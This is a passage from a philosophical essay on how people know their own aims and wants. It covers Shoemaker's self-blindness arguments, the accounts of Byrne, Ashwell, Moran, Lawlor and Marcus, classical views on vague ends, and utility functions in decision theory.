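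*Deliberation and the First Person* accepts that reflective control over one's actions requires self-consciousness but denies that this is true of beliefs. When two claims conflict, at least one is false no matter who believes them, but two aims can conflict without anyone being mistaken. Conflicting aims are a problem only if one person has both, as the nurse might with her application and the care of her father. To notice the problem, she has to know that both aims are hers. The argument from deliberation is therefore stronger for aims than for beliefs.

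### From belief to wants and the will

Shoemaker thought that the argument about George could be extended, with qualifications, to other states. To extend it to wants and intentions, he would need sentences that sound as absurd as Moore's. MIT's notes suggest several and raise the question of whether they are plausible. "Please close the window, but I don't want you to" sounds absurd, at least from someone speaking only for herself, because asking for something normally expresses a want for it. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" is nearly as bad. But people often say, without absurdity, that it would be most desirable to go for a run but that they don't want to.

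George can find out whether he believes that it is raining by considering whether it is, but he cannot find out whether he wants to run by considering whether running would be good. Krista Lawlor objects to Shoemaker that even rational people often have to work out what they want. The extension of Shoemaker's argument to wants is most convincing for those that a person is already acting on or asking others to satisfy, which are also the wants that count as aims.

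In one of his separate arguments about the will, Shoemaker supposed that a woman is self-blind about everything she does intentionally. She should be able to tell us so, but telling us is itself an intentional action, so she would be saying that she was unaware of telling us. If she did not speak intentionally, her words would not be evidence of her condition. Shoemaker also imagined someone who carries out a complicated plan, talking to people as it requires, while repeatedly professing not to know what is going on. He thought we would conclude either that there was no real plan or that two agents shared one body, one with the plan and the other professing ignorance.

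*A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* replies that the woman might claim ignorance only of her past actions, which would not be incoherent. MIT's notes cite real cases that resemble the divided planner, including Ouija boards and alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand makes apparently purposeful movements that the person disowns. These cases are not clearly counterexamples. If a woman's left hand undoes the buttons her right hand has just fastened, we hesitate to say that she is undressing, which is roughly what Shoemaker predicted.

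His discussion of pain shows the connection with wants. Suppose a man is self-blind about pain but still finds it unpleasant, and goes to the cupboard for aspirin. He could not explain why he was going there, so he would hardly be an agent in this part of his life. He resembles Marcus's man who walks to the fridge without knowing that he wants ice cream.

Shoemaker concluded that for a rational creature with the necessary concepts, being in one of these states brings knowledge of it. In a 2009 paper summarised in MIT's notes, he described how this works for belief. Believing something, being rational and having the concept of belief together constitute a second belief, that one believes it. The second belief cannot outlast the first because it contains the first as a part. On this view nobody can falsely think that she believes something, and Shoemaker explained apparent examples as contradictory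 beliefs.

### Whether George would give himself away

Byrne and Paul question the claim that George would behave like everyone else. Suppose his cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain. George is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence supports both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is, so he should be puzzled in a way other people would not be. Shoemaker replied that George's evidence about his belief includes the fact that he has strong evidence of rain. But to have that evidence, George must believe the cat came in wet. Shoemaker therefore assumes that George knows some of his own beliefs, and a self-blind person could not take that knowledge for granted.

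Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, describes a case in which George's behaviour would reveal that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge. George believes that it will rain, but his behaviour misleadingly suggests that he is undecided. The only umbrellas a vendor has left to rent will open only if the customer did not believe, when renting one, that it would rain. Someone with ordinary self-knowledge would see that such an umbrella was useless to her, but George would rent one and get wet.

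On Barnett's account, George avoids Moore's sentence because asserting it would be strong evidence that it was false. People seldom assert what they don't believe, so his assertion would be strong evidence that he believed it was raining, which the sentence denies. This reason doesn't apply to renting an umbrella, which is not strong evidence that he believes it will rain.

The umbrella case depends on what we allow George to do. Shoemaker said that George would answer a question about his belief by answering one about the weather. If he did this at the umbrella stand, he would think "It will rain, so I believe it will" and keep his money. But this method, transparency, is first-personal, since nobody else can find out what George believes by looking at the sky. If we forbid him to use it, he is self-blind, but his behaviour will sometimes show it. Either way, Shoemaker has not described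 someone who is self-blind and yet behaves exactly like everyone else. Barnett finds no contradiction in supposing that a creature unable to use transparency could be rational. He argues that any rational requirement to know one's own beliefs would have to be basic, since it does not follow from requirements such as consistency.

Amy Kind objects in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* (2003) that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Even if George has true, well-founded beliefs about his own mind, he need not have got them by introspection. According to Barnett, Kind also points out that anyone who rejects behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of behaving in certain ways, can accept that two people might behave alike but differ mentally. Byrne and Paul add that George's reasoning may show only that people have a backup for their inner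 sense. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798, but this does not show that ordinary colour vision doesn't exist.

These objections greatly weaken Shoemaker's case against an inner sense, but they do much less to weaken the idea that rational planners know their aims. If George can always work out what he is after from the reasoning that guides him, he knows it, whether or not he also has an inner sense. Merlo (2025), in *Introspection as a (limiting) case of perception*, defends a qualified comparison between introspection and perception. His central example is knowing what one sees, and he extends the account, with provisos, to other "passive" states. A sudden thirst might be one of these, but an aim adopted after deliberation seems much less likely to be.

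### What makes self-blindness impossible, if it is

Parrott agrees with Shoemaker that self-blindness is impossible but disagrees about why. Shoemaker thought that if a want and the belief that one has it were separate, someone could have the want without any first-person access to it, just as trees could exist without anyone able to see them. Parrott replies that trees can exist on their own, whereas wants and beliefs always belong to someone. Two properties can be separate even if a certain kind of individual cannot have one without the other. So self-blindness may be impossible because of the nature of rational persons rather than the nature of wants.

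To show what rationality requires, Parrott imagines noticing that he checks his locks, walks fast and glances over his shoulder, and concluding that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour is good evidence that he has this belief but no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If he always learned about his beliefs this way, he could never treat them as depending on his reasons for them. Parrott thinks a rational person must normally be able to do that, both for beliefs and for wants and intentions that respond to judgment. But discovering one belief from his nervous habits does not make him irrational.

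On this view a rational person is disposed to recognise her attitudes, but tiredness or distraction can prevent it. Parrott thinks this explains ordinary self-ignorance more simply than Shoemaker's view does. Someone might believe that degrees from her own university are far better than others and fail to notice that she believes it, even when she considers the question carefully. Her failure would be harder to explain if having a belief partly consisted in believing that one has it.

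Since 2019, Daniel Stoljar has defended a rationalist account of self-knowledge, which also explains it in terms of what it is to be rational. On this account, if a rational person believes something and considers whether she believes it, she will believe that she does. She can answer that question by considering the world because she is rational.

Quassim Cassam and Hilary Kornblith think such accounts are too demanding for real thinkers. Cassam says that people are reluctant to criticise their own reasons and often keep a belief after recognising that the evidence is against it. Kornblith argues that people and animals can revise their beliefs quite well without reflecting on them. Another worry is that if rationality required people to know about all their own beliefs, anyone who believed that it was raining would also have to believe that she believed it, believe that she believed that,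 and so on without end.

Barnett does not think the endless series is decisive, because a rationalist could require only that people have no false beliefs about their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers make the weaker claim that anyone in certain mental states is justified in believing that she is in them, even if she doesn't believe it. Parrott replies to Cassam that a person need not remember her reasons or have deliberated, as long as she takes her belief to have adequate support. This is a fair defence of the claim about rational agents. But people are rational only to a degree, so we cannot infer how many of their own aims they miss from what a fully rational agent would know.

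### Critical reasoning and responsibility

Tyler Burge and Akeel Bilgrami connect self-knowledge with being answerable for one's attitudes. Burge's argument, as Parrott describes it, is about critical reasoning, in which people examine their beliefs and the reasons for them. If I find that my reasons for a belief are bad, I thereby have a reason to change the belief. Burge thinks this connection would not be immediate if I knew my beliefs only from my behaviour.

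The same is true of aims. If the nurse knew hers only by observation, she could judge that the post was not worth having, but she would then have to wait and see whether she stopped filling in the form. Parrott thinks Burge puts too much weight on critical reflection, because people's beliefs should respond to their reasons even when they never examine them.

Bilgrami (2021), in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, makes the strongest claim. He holds that beliefs and desires are by nature known to those who have them, and that people's beliefs about their own beliefs and desires are by nature true. His reason is that we resent people and hold them responsible for what they do, which he thinks makes sense only if they know the beliefs and desires they act on.

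Bilgrami applies this only to beliefs and desires understood as commitments, which are states that a person is prepared to criticise herself for failing to live up to. Parrott notes that, for Bilgrami, any state a person is ignorant of must be of a different kind. Bilgrami holds that a self-deceived person does know her real attitude but also has another one that is inconsistent with the attitude she claims to have.

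This restriction makes Bilgrami's claim easier to defend but less informative about hidden aims. If a desire counts as a commitment only when the person would accept criticism for failing to live up to it, we should expect people to know their commitments. A person's unacknowledged wish to outrank her sister could still affect which jobs she applied for, even if we didn't call it a commitment. We also resent people for acting on motives they have not admitted to themselves. Bilgrami could reply that we resent their failure to face the motive, but he would then be admitting that a motive can guide people who don't acknowledge it.

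### A single hidden aim

Shoemaker's arguments concern someone with no first-person access to her mind. Parrott says that lacking such access to some of one's beliefs is not self-blindness, and that everyone is in that position some of the time. Shoemaker's arguments might still show that even a single aim is harder to hide from oneself. Two examples help test this.

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), J. David Velleman imagines that he meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had turned into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies so hurtful.

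Moore's paradox doesn't rule out a rational agent that is blind to its own wants. During the quarrel, Velleman would have denied that he was ending the friendship, so he would not have said "I am ending this friendship, but I don't intend to". George avoids contradicting himself by matching what he says about his mind to what he says about the world, and Velleman could have done the same without knowing about his resolution. If asked whether he wanted to end the friendship, he could have considered how much it was worth to him and sincerely said no.

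Burge's argument is more relevant because it shows what Velleman's ignorance prevented him from doing. He could not ask himself whether an old friendship was worth ending over a small matter, because he did not know that he had resolved to end it. If he had known, he might have dropped the resolution or carried it out more kindly. The resolution was therefore outside his rational control. That is a good reason to call him less than fully rational that afternoon, but not to deny that he had the resolution.

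Velleman concluded that he could reasonably say his resentment had been speaking, and that the decision had formed in him without his making it. This is close to Shoemaker's suggestion that a plan may not belong to its apparent author if that person knows nothing about it. To decide whether ending the friendship was really an aim, we would need to know how flexible Velleman's behaviour was. If the friend had apologised halfway through the quarrel and Velleman had calmed down, ordinary anger would be enough to explain the quarrel. If he had instead brushed the apology aside and brought up an older grievance, something would have been guiding him towards a break.

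The man in Marcus's example undermines his brother by finishing the brother's sentences but tells himself that he is being helpful. Unlike Velleman, he acts from habit. Suppose his wife asks whether he is trying to undermine his brother. He considers whether that would be good, finds the idea cruel, and answers no. People normally know their aims by this method, but here it makes his mistake worse, because he learns which aim he can justify while another is also guiding him.

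Shoemaker or Bilgrami might reply that the man does know, deep down, but also has a contradictory belief. It could be evidence of this if he stops interrupting when their mother, who would notice, comes into the room. But this wouldn't show that he knows, because a hidden aim that responded to the risk of discovery could produce the same behaviour. Even if he does know in some sense, he cannot use the knowledge to answer his wife or to question what he is doing, so for most practical purposes he is as badly off as if he didn't know.

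These cases do not support the idea that all of a rational agent's aims could be hidden at once. Velleman knew that he was answering his friend and that he had come to settle a disagreement. Marcus's man knows that he is finishing his brother's sentences and can say why he thinks he is doing it. In each case the hidden aim affects how the man pursues an aim he knows about. If he knew none of his aims, he could not tell himself what he was doing, like the man who goes to the cupboard without knowing that he is after aspirin.

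So the arguments make it very hard to imagine someone who plans and has the idea of an aim but is unaware of all her aims, though Barnett is right that they do not prove this impossible. She could still be unaware of a particular aim that she never reasons from, even if it has shaped her choices for years.

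## How people find out what they want

It is ordinary not to know yet what one wants, though it is strange to have an aim without knowing it. Suppose the nurse's friend had asked her in the spring, soon after her sister's promotion, whether she wanted to run a ward, and the nurse had said she wasn't sure. She had no plan yet, so she could not have answered by continuing to reason about means. Philosophers disagree about how she could have found out. She might have considered whether the job was a good one, noticed how it struck her, made up her mind about it, or asked herself why she kept thinking about it.

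### From "desirable" to "I want it"

In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne imagines a companion asking whether he wants to eat at a sushi bar across town or at an Indian restaurant across the street. To answer, he thinks about the restaurants rather than his own mind. He considers the food, the décor and the bother of crossing town, decides the Indian restaurant is the best option, and says he wants to go there.

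This suggests a rule: if doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it. Byrne finds two faults with it. He might know that he would also like to go to the sushi bar, although it is only second best. Or he might dislike both cuisines and go out only because his companion would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish his poetry. The Indian restaurant could then be the best option even though he knows that he doesn't want to go. So Byrne replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or excellent:

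*If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.*

Under Byrne's rule for desire, a person who judges an option desirable concludes that they want it. Unlike his rule for belief, this rule can lead to a false conclusion. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, and not wanting to go. But people mostly want what they judge to be desirable, so anyone who follows the rule will mostly be right about what they want. This holds even if the judgment is mistaken, since a person who wrongly thinks a restaurant is good will usually still want to eat there.

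The rule works only in one's own case. Byrne imagines an office worker, Pam, who doesn't know that there will be a traffic jam tomorrow. Because of the jam, walking to work may be desirable for her, but she wants to drive. Byrne can therefore explain why people know their own wants in a way that nobody else can know them, without appealing to an inner sense. He grants that the rule's reliability does not prove that it yields knowledge, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who deny that it does.

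Byrne argues that people deciding what to do rarely consider their own desires, so "desirable" in the rule doesn't just mean "desired". If it did, a person would have to know what she wanted before she could use the rule. When Byrne wonders whether to join a discussion in the department lounge, he asks himself whether the others will applaud his remarks or whether he will embarrass himself, rather than whether he wants to join in.

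Byrne also has to explain why the man on the sofa doesn't follow the rule and conclude that he wants to go cycling. Byrne says that other evidence can block the inference, just as a trusted forecast can stop someone from inferring rain from dark clouds. The man knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, and he sees nothing good about staying there. If he wanted to cycle, he would have no reason not to get up, so he concludes that he doesn't want to.

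### When value and wanting come apart

Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, objects that this exception covers too few cases. The sofa may be comfortable, which makes staying there desirable too, so Byrne's exception doesn't apply. By his rule, the person on the sofa should then conclude that she wants to exercise, even though she knows she doesn't. The problem also arises where laziness isn't involved. Ashwell judges that it would be valuable to have children in a loving home, and she thinks the childless life she intends to lead also has a lot going for it, but she finds no desire in herself to have children.

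Ashwell adds that Byrne has the order wrong. If staying on the sofa has no merit, the only reason she could give for staying is that she doesn't want to exercise, so she must know this before she intends to stay. This argument is weaker, because people can lie on a sofa without having decided to for a reason. But the example of children alone shows that Byrne's rule needs more exceptions than he gives it.

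People also want things they judge to be bad for them, such as another glass of wine. Byrne could say that the wine is desirable in the weak sense that there is something to be said for it. *Knowing Our Desires*, an earlier draft of Ashwell's paper, points out that this makes the opposite problem worse. There is something to be said for burning precious family photographs on a cold night, since they would give off heat, but Ashwell knows she has no desire to burn them.

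Ashwell's alternative replaces judgments of value with appearances of value. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look different in length even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, another glass of wine can look good to Ashwell although she judges that it would be a mistake. Conversely, she believes her dentist that flossing is desirable, but it doesn't appeal to her. On this account, a person comes to believe that she wants something, or that she doesn't, based on how it strikes her. The nurse might have agreed in the spring that running a ward was valuable work, as her colleagues had always told her, but she would still have had to notice whether the idea attracted her.

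Ashwell's account handles the difficult cases better, but it has to assume more. She accepts that people would need some capacity for seeing value in things, or seeming to, and that their wants would probably have to cause these appearances. Transparency was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such special mechanism.

She was even more doubtful in her earlier draft. There she observes that finding a thing attractive seems to go with liking it rather than with being motivated to get it, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has suggested that different brain systems underlie liking and motivation. She also argues that if people learned what they wanted from an attractiveness that seemed to belong to the object, young children should often assume that everyone wants the same things. But in the research she cites, children recognise at about two and a half that people want different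 things, earlier than they recognise that people believe different things. She concludes that people must look partly at themselves to know what they want.

In *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, Shimamura (2021) argues that Ashwell's method already involves looking inward, because "Does this appear desirable to me?" is a question about one's own mind. This seems too hasty when a person's desire and judgment don't conflict. A thirsty person can look at a glass of water and say "I want that" without thinking about appearances. But the method is least outward-looking in the cases of conflict that led Ashwell to propose it. A drinker who thinks more wine would be a mistake has to notice something about herself to separate how the wine looks to her from how good she judges it to be.

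Shimamura also describes a mood in which a person, at the end of a terrible day, may want to ruin the little he has achieved because doing so would be worthless. If nothing about the prospect looks good to him, he could not discover this want by asking himself what looks good.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran holds that a rational person can answer "Do I want this?" by considering whether the thing is worth wanting. When she weighs the reasons and concludes that it is, she comes to want it or confirms that she already does, and so knows that she wants it. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran stresses that people need not have formed most of their attitudes by deliberating. They need only be entitled to assume, when they do deliberate, that their conclusion settles what their attitude is.

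Moran calls this way of knowing an attitude avowal, and he contrasts it with attributing the attitude to oneself on the evidence. Suppose a therapist tells a man that he wants revenge on his former business partner. He trusts her, looks back over his conduct and comes to know that she is right. But he sees no reason for revenge, so he could not have learned this by asking whether revenge was worth having. Moran says that for someone who learns of her feelings only from such evidence, the information "may as well be about some other person". He also holds that an attitude can remain fully repressed even after a person learns that he has it. The man is estranged from his want because he cannot endorse it, whether or not he learns where it came from.

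Moran does not think avowal frees people from their neuroses. He discusses a patient, Mr A, whom the psychoanalyst and philosopher Jonathan Lear describes as living in a world of betrayal. Mr A can always find reasons for feeling betrayed, so avowing the feeling would be another way for him to defend himself against the truth.

Moran admits that his account fits wants less closely than it fits beliefs. He can see that a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva is worth wanting in some way without wanting either. He can also imagine wanting something because it is trivial and disgusting, being ashamed of the want, and still acknowledging it as his own. Ashwell makes a similar point about her wish to watch more television when she should be working. She doesn't endorse the wish, but she feels guilty about it, which she would hardly do if it seemed like somebody else's. People can therefore disapprove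 of a want without being estranged from it in the way the therapist's patient is.

Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, raises a different difficulty, using Moran's own example of someone who wants to change jobs. If she is asking whether a new job would be good, her answer may not match what she wants, just as a person can decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. If she is asking whether the job attracts her, she has to consider how much she wants the things it offers, so she must already know some of her wants. The nurse could have concluded that she wanted the post because it would give her a say over staffing, but only if she already knew that she wanted such a say. On Webber's argument, making up one's mind can add to what one knows about one's wants, but it cannot be the original source of that knowledge.

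### Katherine's question

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young mother, Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been thinking about for months. Lawlor thinks that deliberating about whether a second child would be good for the family would tell Katherine what to want, but she also needs to know what she does want.

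So Katherine begins to notice that, when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself "I want another child" to see whether the matter then feels settled. It may not, since she has long felt wistful about her son growing up.

She then prompts her imagination more actively by asking herself why she keeps thinking about this. She replays the scenes that come to her, including the crying and the night feeds, and enjoys dwelling on them. She might also notice that every child she imagines is exactly like the son she already has, and that she daydreams about stopping him from growing up. That would suggest another explanation, that she wants to relive her son's early years. She could not have distinguished this from wanting another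 child just by judging that children are valuable.

Lawlor calls this method causal self-interpretation. Katherine starts with her imaginings, memories, feelings and snatches of inner speech, asks what makes her keep having them, and infers the want that best explains them. She isn't asking what it would be rational for her to imagine. She also has to interpret the evidence as a whole. If she felt only surprise at her acquaintance's news, that supports the conclusion much less than envy would.

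Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine is right in concluding that she wants a child. The want explains why she has been thinking about babies so much, and once she has accepted it, her imaginings change. She starts to feel hope or excitement, and she asks "how might we?" instead of whether she wants a child. Neither sign is conclusive. Some people are so uncomfortable with not knowing that they cling to the first answer they think of, while others never trust any answer. People also try out a want before they are sure of it, as Katherine does if she keeps the baby clothes for now.

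The change in Katherine's imaginings seems to be weaker evidence that she already wanted a child than her memories and envy are. She would also have begun to look forward to a child if she had talked herself into wanting one that afternoon. The memories and envy came before she had an answer to defend, though they might have another cause, such as sadness at how quickly her son is growing.

Lawlor calls knowledge gained in this way a cognitive accomplishment. She means that Katherine's want exists independently of her belief about it, that discovering it takes effort, and that Katherine could have got it wrong. On Moran's view, Katherine's effort would go into forming the want, and if she failed, she would have failed to make up her mind. On Shoemaker's view, a rational person who wants something thereby knows that she wants it, so Katherine would have nothing to discover.

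Shoemaker proposed that a rational person who wants something will, other things being equal, say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and will therefore also say yes to "Do you want this?" Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine is rational and knows what wanting is, but she would still not know what to say. She would have to attend to the thoughts and feelings the question stirred up and infer what they meant, although Shoemaker's proposal was supposed to make such inference unnecessary.

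A defender of Shoemaker could say that Katherine has no definite want until she knows about it. Lawlor replies that this misdescribes the experience of someone who feels that she either does or doesn't want another child and that it matters which is true. That feeling could be mistaken, but the months of envy and daydreaming make it reasonable to think that something in her was already inclined towards a child.

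Lawlor accepts that people may well know simple wants, such as wanting a cool drink, without having to work them out, and she excludes from her claim wants that some systematic barrier keeps unconscious. Katherine's case counts against the claim that a rational person automatically knows each of her wants. But Katherine is not self-blind, since she knows many of her other wants without any of this work.

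### Anticipated pleasure

Marcus thinks that a person could correctly infer that she has a want and still not be in a position to act on it. He is concerned with wants that involve the prospect of pleasure, and he gives three examples about a woman called Issa:

1. Issa is hungry but doesn't know what she wants. Her roommate Rudy tells her that it is ice cream, because she is always happy when she chooses it and always regrets choosing anything else. She takes his word for it and fetches the scoop.
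2. Issa feels listless. Ice cream has pulled her out of this mood before, so she wanders over to the freezer to see whether it will do so again.
3. Issa wakes in the night dying for a bowl of ice cream. She tosses and turns for a while, then throws off the blanket and marches to the freezer.

Marcus thinks the woman acts on a want for ice cream in the ordinary way only when she wakes in the night. When she listens to Rudy, she is following advice about what will please her, and might need willpower to do it. When she is listless, she wants the feeling to stop, and a pill that stopped it would do just as well. Good evidence that she wants ice cream does not make the thought of it attractive to her.

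On Marcus's account, wanting ice cream in this sense is taking pleasure in the thought of eating it. He calls this pleasure a shadow of the pleasure of eating. Issa doesn't have to infer what the feeling is about, any more than someone enjoying ice cream has to infer what she is enjoying. She imagines something, and if the thought pleases her, she feels drawn towards the real thing. Marcus allows that causal self-interpretation can help a person reach this state. For example, Katherine might infer that she wants another child and then begin to look forward to having one, after which she would no longer need the inference.

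Marcus also objects that Byrne's rule is less outward-looking than it seems. In judging that ice cream is desirable, Issa judges that it tastes good to her, which is partly a fact about her. But Marcus thinks some wants follow from judgments about the world. When he divides the breakfast bacon equally between his children because that is fair, he knows he wants an equal split just by knowing what he has judged to be fair, not by anticipating pleasure. This suggests that Moran's method and Byrne's rule work best for wants that come from a judgment about what to do, and worst for cravings.

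The method of imagining a pleasure fails when the real thing doesn't provide it. Marcus holds that a person knows what he wants only if the thing he pursues yields the pleasure he anticipated. Marcus imagines a man who thinks he wants an affair with the actor Shia LaBeouf, has one and is miserable. The man could say that he thought he wanted the affair but didn't, or that he wanted it and it was a mistake. Marcus takes the first description as the basic one. He thinks mistakes like this are common and need not involve repression. The actor may have behaved just as the man expected, and the man may have been wrong only about his own response. People often lack the experience to imagine their responses accurately.

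It is hard to accept that the man never wanted the affair. He thought about it with pleasure, went to some trouble to bring it about and would have been disappointed if he had been turned down. His misery shows that he was wrong about what he would enjoy, but people can want things they don't enjoy. On Marcus's account, whether Katherine now knows that she wants another child would depend on how she finds life with two children years later. Marcus recognises a second sense of "want", in which people want whatever the anticipation of pleasure leads them to pursue. He regards this sense as less basic, but it is the one that bears on what a person is pursuing, and the man was certainly pursuing an affair.

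### From a want to an aim

All these methods are for people who are still wondering whether they want something. Once Katherine starts asking how she and her partner might manage with a second child, and rearranges her work to fit, she knows from her planning what she is pursuing and doesn't have to go back to her daydreams for evidence.

A person can know what she is pursuing even if she is unsure whether she wants it. Lawlor points out that she may discover that an end she is pursuing is not what she wants. The nurse might send off her form, begin to dread the interview and wonder whether she had ever wanted to be a manager, but she would still know that she was applying for the post. When Issa takes Rudy's advice, she knows that she is going to get some ice cream, although she doesn't yet feel like eating any. Doubts about how well people know what they want therefore don't automatically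 apply to their knowledge of what they are pursuing.

Lawlor's method is also easy to confuse with asking why someone came to have a want, because both involve looking for causes. Katherine reasons from her imaginings back to the want that produces them, but she doesn't ask what produced the want. She could be right that she wants another child without knowing whether the want began with her acquaintance's pregnancy or with loneliness in her own childhood.

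Lawlor has people ask whether they keep thinking about something because they want it or because of social pressure. But the hints from Katherine's mother might make her daydream about babies without wanting one, or they might have made her want one, and that want now causes the daydreams. The daydreams could be much the same either way. If they stopped whenever her mother was away for a month, that would be some evidence that Katherine didn't want a child. If they continued, she would have better reason to think that she did, but she still wouldn't know whether her mother's hints had led her to want one.

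## Choosing rationally with an aim known only in outline

Once Katherine has decided to have a second child, she can plan for one without knowing what age gap she wants. Most aims start out this sketchy, and some, such as living well, may never become much clearer. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of an aim a person needs to know to pursue it sensibly.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that every soul does everything for the sake of the good, sensing that it exists but unable to say adequately what it is. Most people say that the good is pleasure, but then have to admit that some pleasures are bad. Cleverer people say that it is knowledge, but when asked what it is knowledge of, they answer "the good". Yet according to Socrates, nobody is content with what merely seems good, even though many would settle for seeming just.

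Socrates thinks that people who don't know what is good don't benefit from anything else. He worries particularly about rulers, who he thinks should not make do with an outline. He compares people who have true opinions without understanding to blind men who go the right way.

Aristotle suggests in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that knowing the chief good would help people as having a mark to aim at helps archers. In the translation quoted in *Aristotle's Ethics Book I*, he proposes to determine what that good is "in outline at least". An archer has to see where the target is, but she can shoot well without knowing what it is made of. An outline could still be too vague to help, as it would be if thick mist kept her from telling the target from a tree.

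In *Man's Ultimate End*, written in the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explains how people can share an aim and still pursue different things by distinguishing the concept of an ultimate end from the thing in which a person looks for it. Everyone wants to be fulfilled, but some look for fulfilment in riches and others in pleasure, just as everyone likes sweetness but some prefer wine and others honey. A miser could therefore be right that he wants a fulfilled life and wrong that money will give him one. If he lost interest in money on finding that it left him empty, he had been pursuing it for the sake of fulfilment, but if he went on hoarding, money had become a final aim. The distinction is useful even if one doubts Aquinas's further claim that each person has only one ultimate end.

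Aquinas also distinguishes two ways of knowing an end in *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*. An animal perceives what it wants and pursues it at once. A person can also think of the thing as an end, see how various means relate to it, and so deliberate about whether to pursue it. Aquinas calls this second kind of knowledge perfect, but it need not be detailed. The nurse who wants to run a ward somewhere has it, even though she has no particular ward in mind. A dog lacks it even if it sees every detail of the bone it wants.

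### Making a vague end specific

Finding means is only one way of reasoning towards an end. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that Aristotle's phrase "toward the end" covers two relations. A thing can be a means to the end, as a cloak is to covering the body in the cold or a drug is to relieving pain. In these cases the end is already definite, and the person only has to find something that will bring it about. A thing can also be part or all of the end. For the nurse, for example, independence at work might consist in running her own ward.

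*Why Prefer a System of Desires* quotes an everyday example from Bernard Williams. People who want entertainment may have to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. They can't look for the cheapest way to have one until they have some idea whether they would rather see a film or have friends to supper. If they choose the supper, it will be the entertaining evening, rather than a cause of one later. Williams described this kind of decision as finding a "constitutive solution".

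A decision about how to specify an end can be mistaken. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treats specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, since we wish for something because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it. A self-indulgent man may be excellent at finding means and get exactly what he had in mind, but his choices show that he has misconceived what a good life is.

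In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or two norms, distinct from both finding means and applying a rule by deduction. If the nurse's end were a strict rule, such as "take any post running a ward", she could deduce that she must accept a post with permanent night shifts. Richardson argues that the ends people begin with need not be absolute in this way. The nurse can therefore move from wanting to run a ward to wanting to run one without working permanent nights, and regard this as a clearer version of the same end.

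*Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's dissertation, addresses the worry that the nurse could add whatever conditions she liked. A person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them, and those ends may conflict. For example, if the nurse wants to look after her father, she has a reason to prefer a ward within an hour of his house. Richardson draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to explain how someone could weigh such considerations without being arbitrary.

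Even then, there may be several equally reasonable ways to fill in the outline. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* defends, with qualifications, Williams's view that what a person has reason to do is sometimes indeterminate, partly because deliberation relies on imagination and not on rules. Suppose the nurse doesn't know whether she would prefer a surgical ward or a children's ward. A day on each might reveal a leaning she hadn't noticed, but if she has none, she will have to choose without one.

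### Having a utility function without knowing it

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents what an agent is after by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One might think that an agent would have to know this function in order to choose rationally. A representation theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s shows why this is not so. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known chances, and it assumes that the preferences meet four conditions:

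1. **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to the agent as Y.
4. **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, then the agent also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

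For any agent who meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their chances.

We could work out part of the nurse's function by asking her to compare gambles. Let a ward in the distant city score 1 and her present job score 0. Suppose she is indifferent between a ward in her own town and a gamble with a 70% chance of the distant ward and a 30% chance of keeping her present job. The ward in her own town then scores 0.7. She may never have thought of that number, and might be surprised that it is so high.

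In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that doesn't take the chances as given. In his framework, states of the world are outside the agent's control, and each act leads to a better or worse consequence depending on the state (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among acts are coherent enough, they determine both a utility function and the probabilities the agent assigns to the states.

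None of these conditions concerns what the agent believes about itself. A rat with coherent preferences among gambles for food would have a utility function, even though it has no concept of a preference. So coherent choices are not evidence that an agent knows its aims. The theorems also don't show that the agent consults a utility function when it chooses, since the function may only summarize its preferences. Human preferences often don't fit the conditions. For example, in the 1950s Maurice Allais devised choices between gambles in which many people violate independence.

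A utility function can also fail to distinguish two aims. Suppose in every outcome we describe to the nurse, running a ward would also mean outranking her sister. Her preferences could then be the same whether she wanted authority or victory over her sister. To tell which she wanted, we would have to ask about an outcome in which she runs a ward and her sister runs the hospital.

### Being unsure which function is one's own

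If an agent can have a utility function without knowing it, the agent can also be unsure which function it has. One way to choose in this position is to treat the question like any other uncertainty and average over the possible answers:

*EU(a) = Σᵢ P(uᵢ) × uᵢ(a)*

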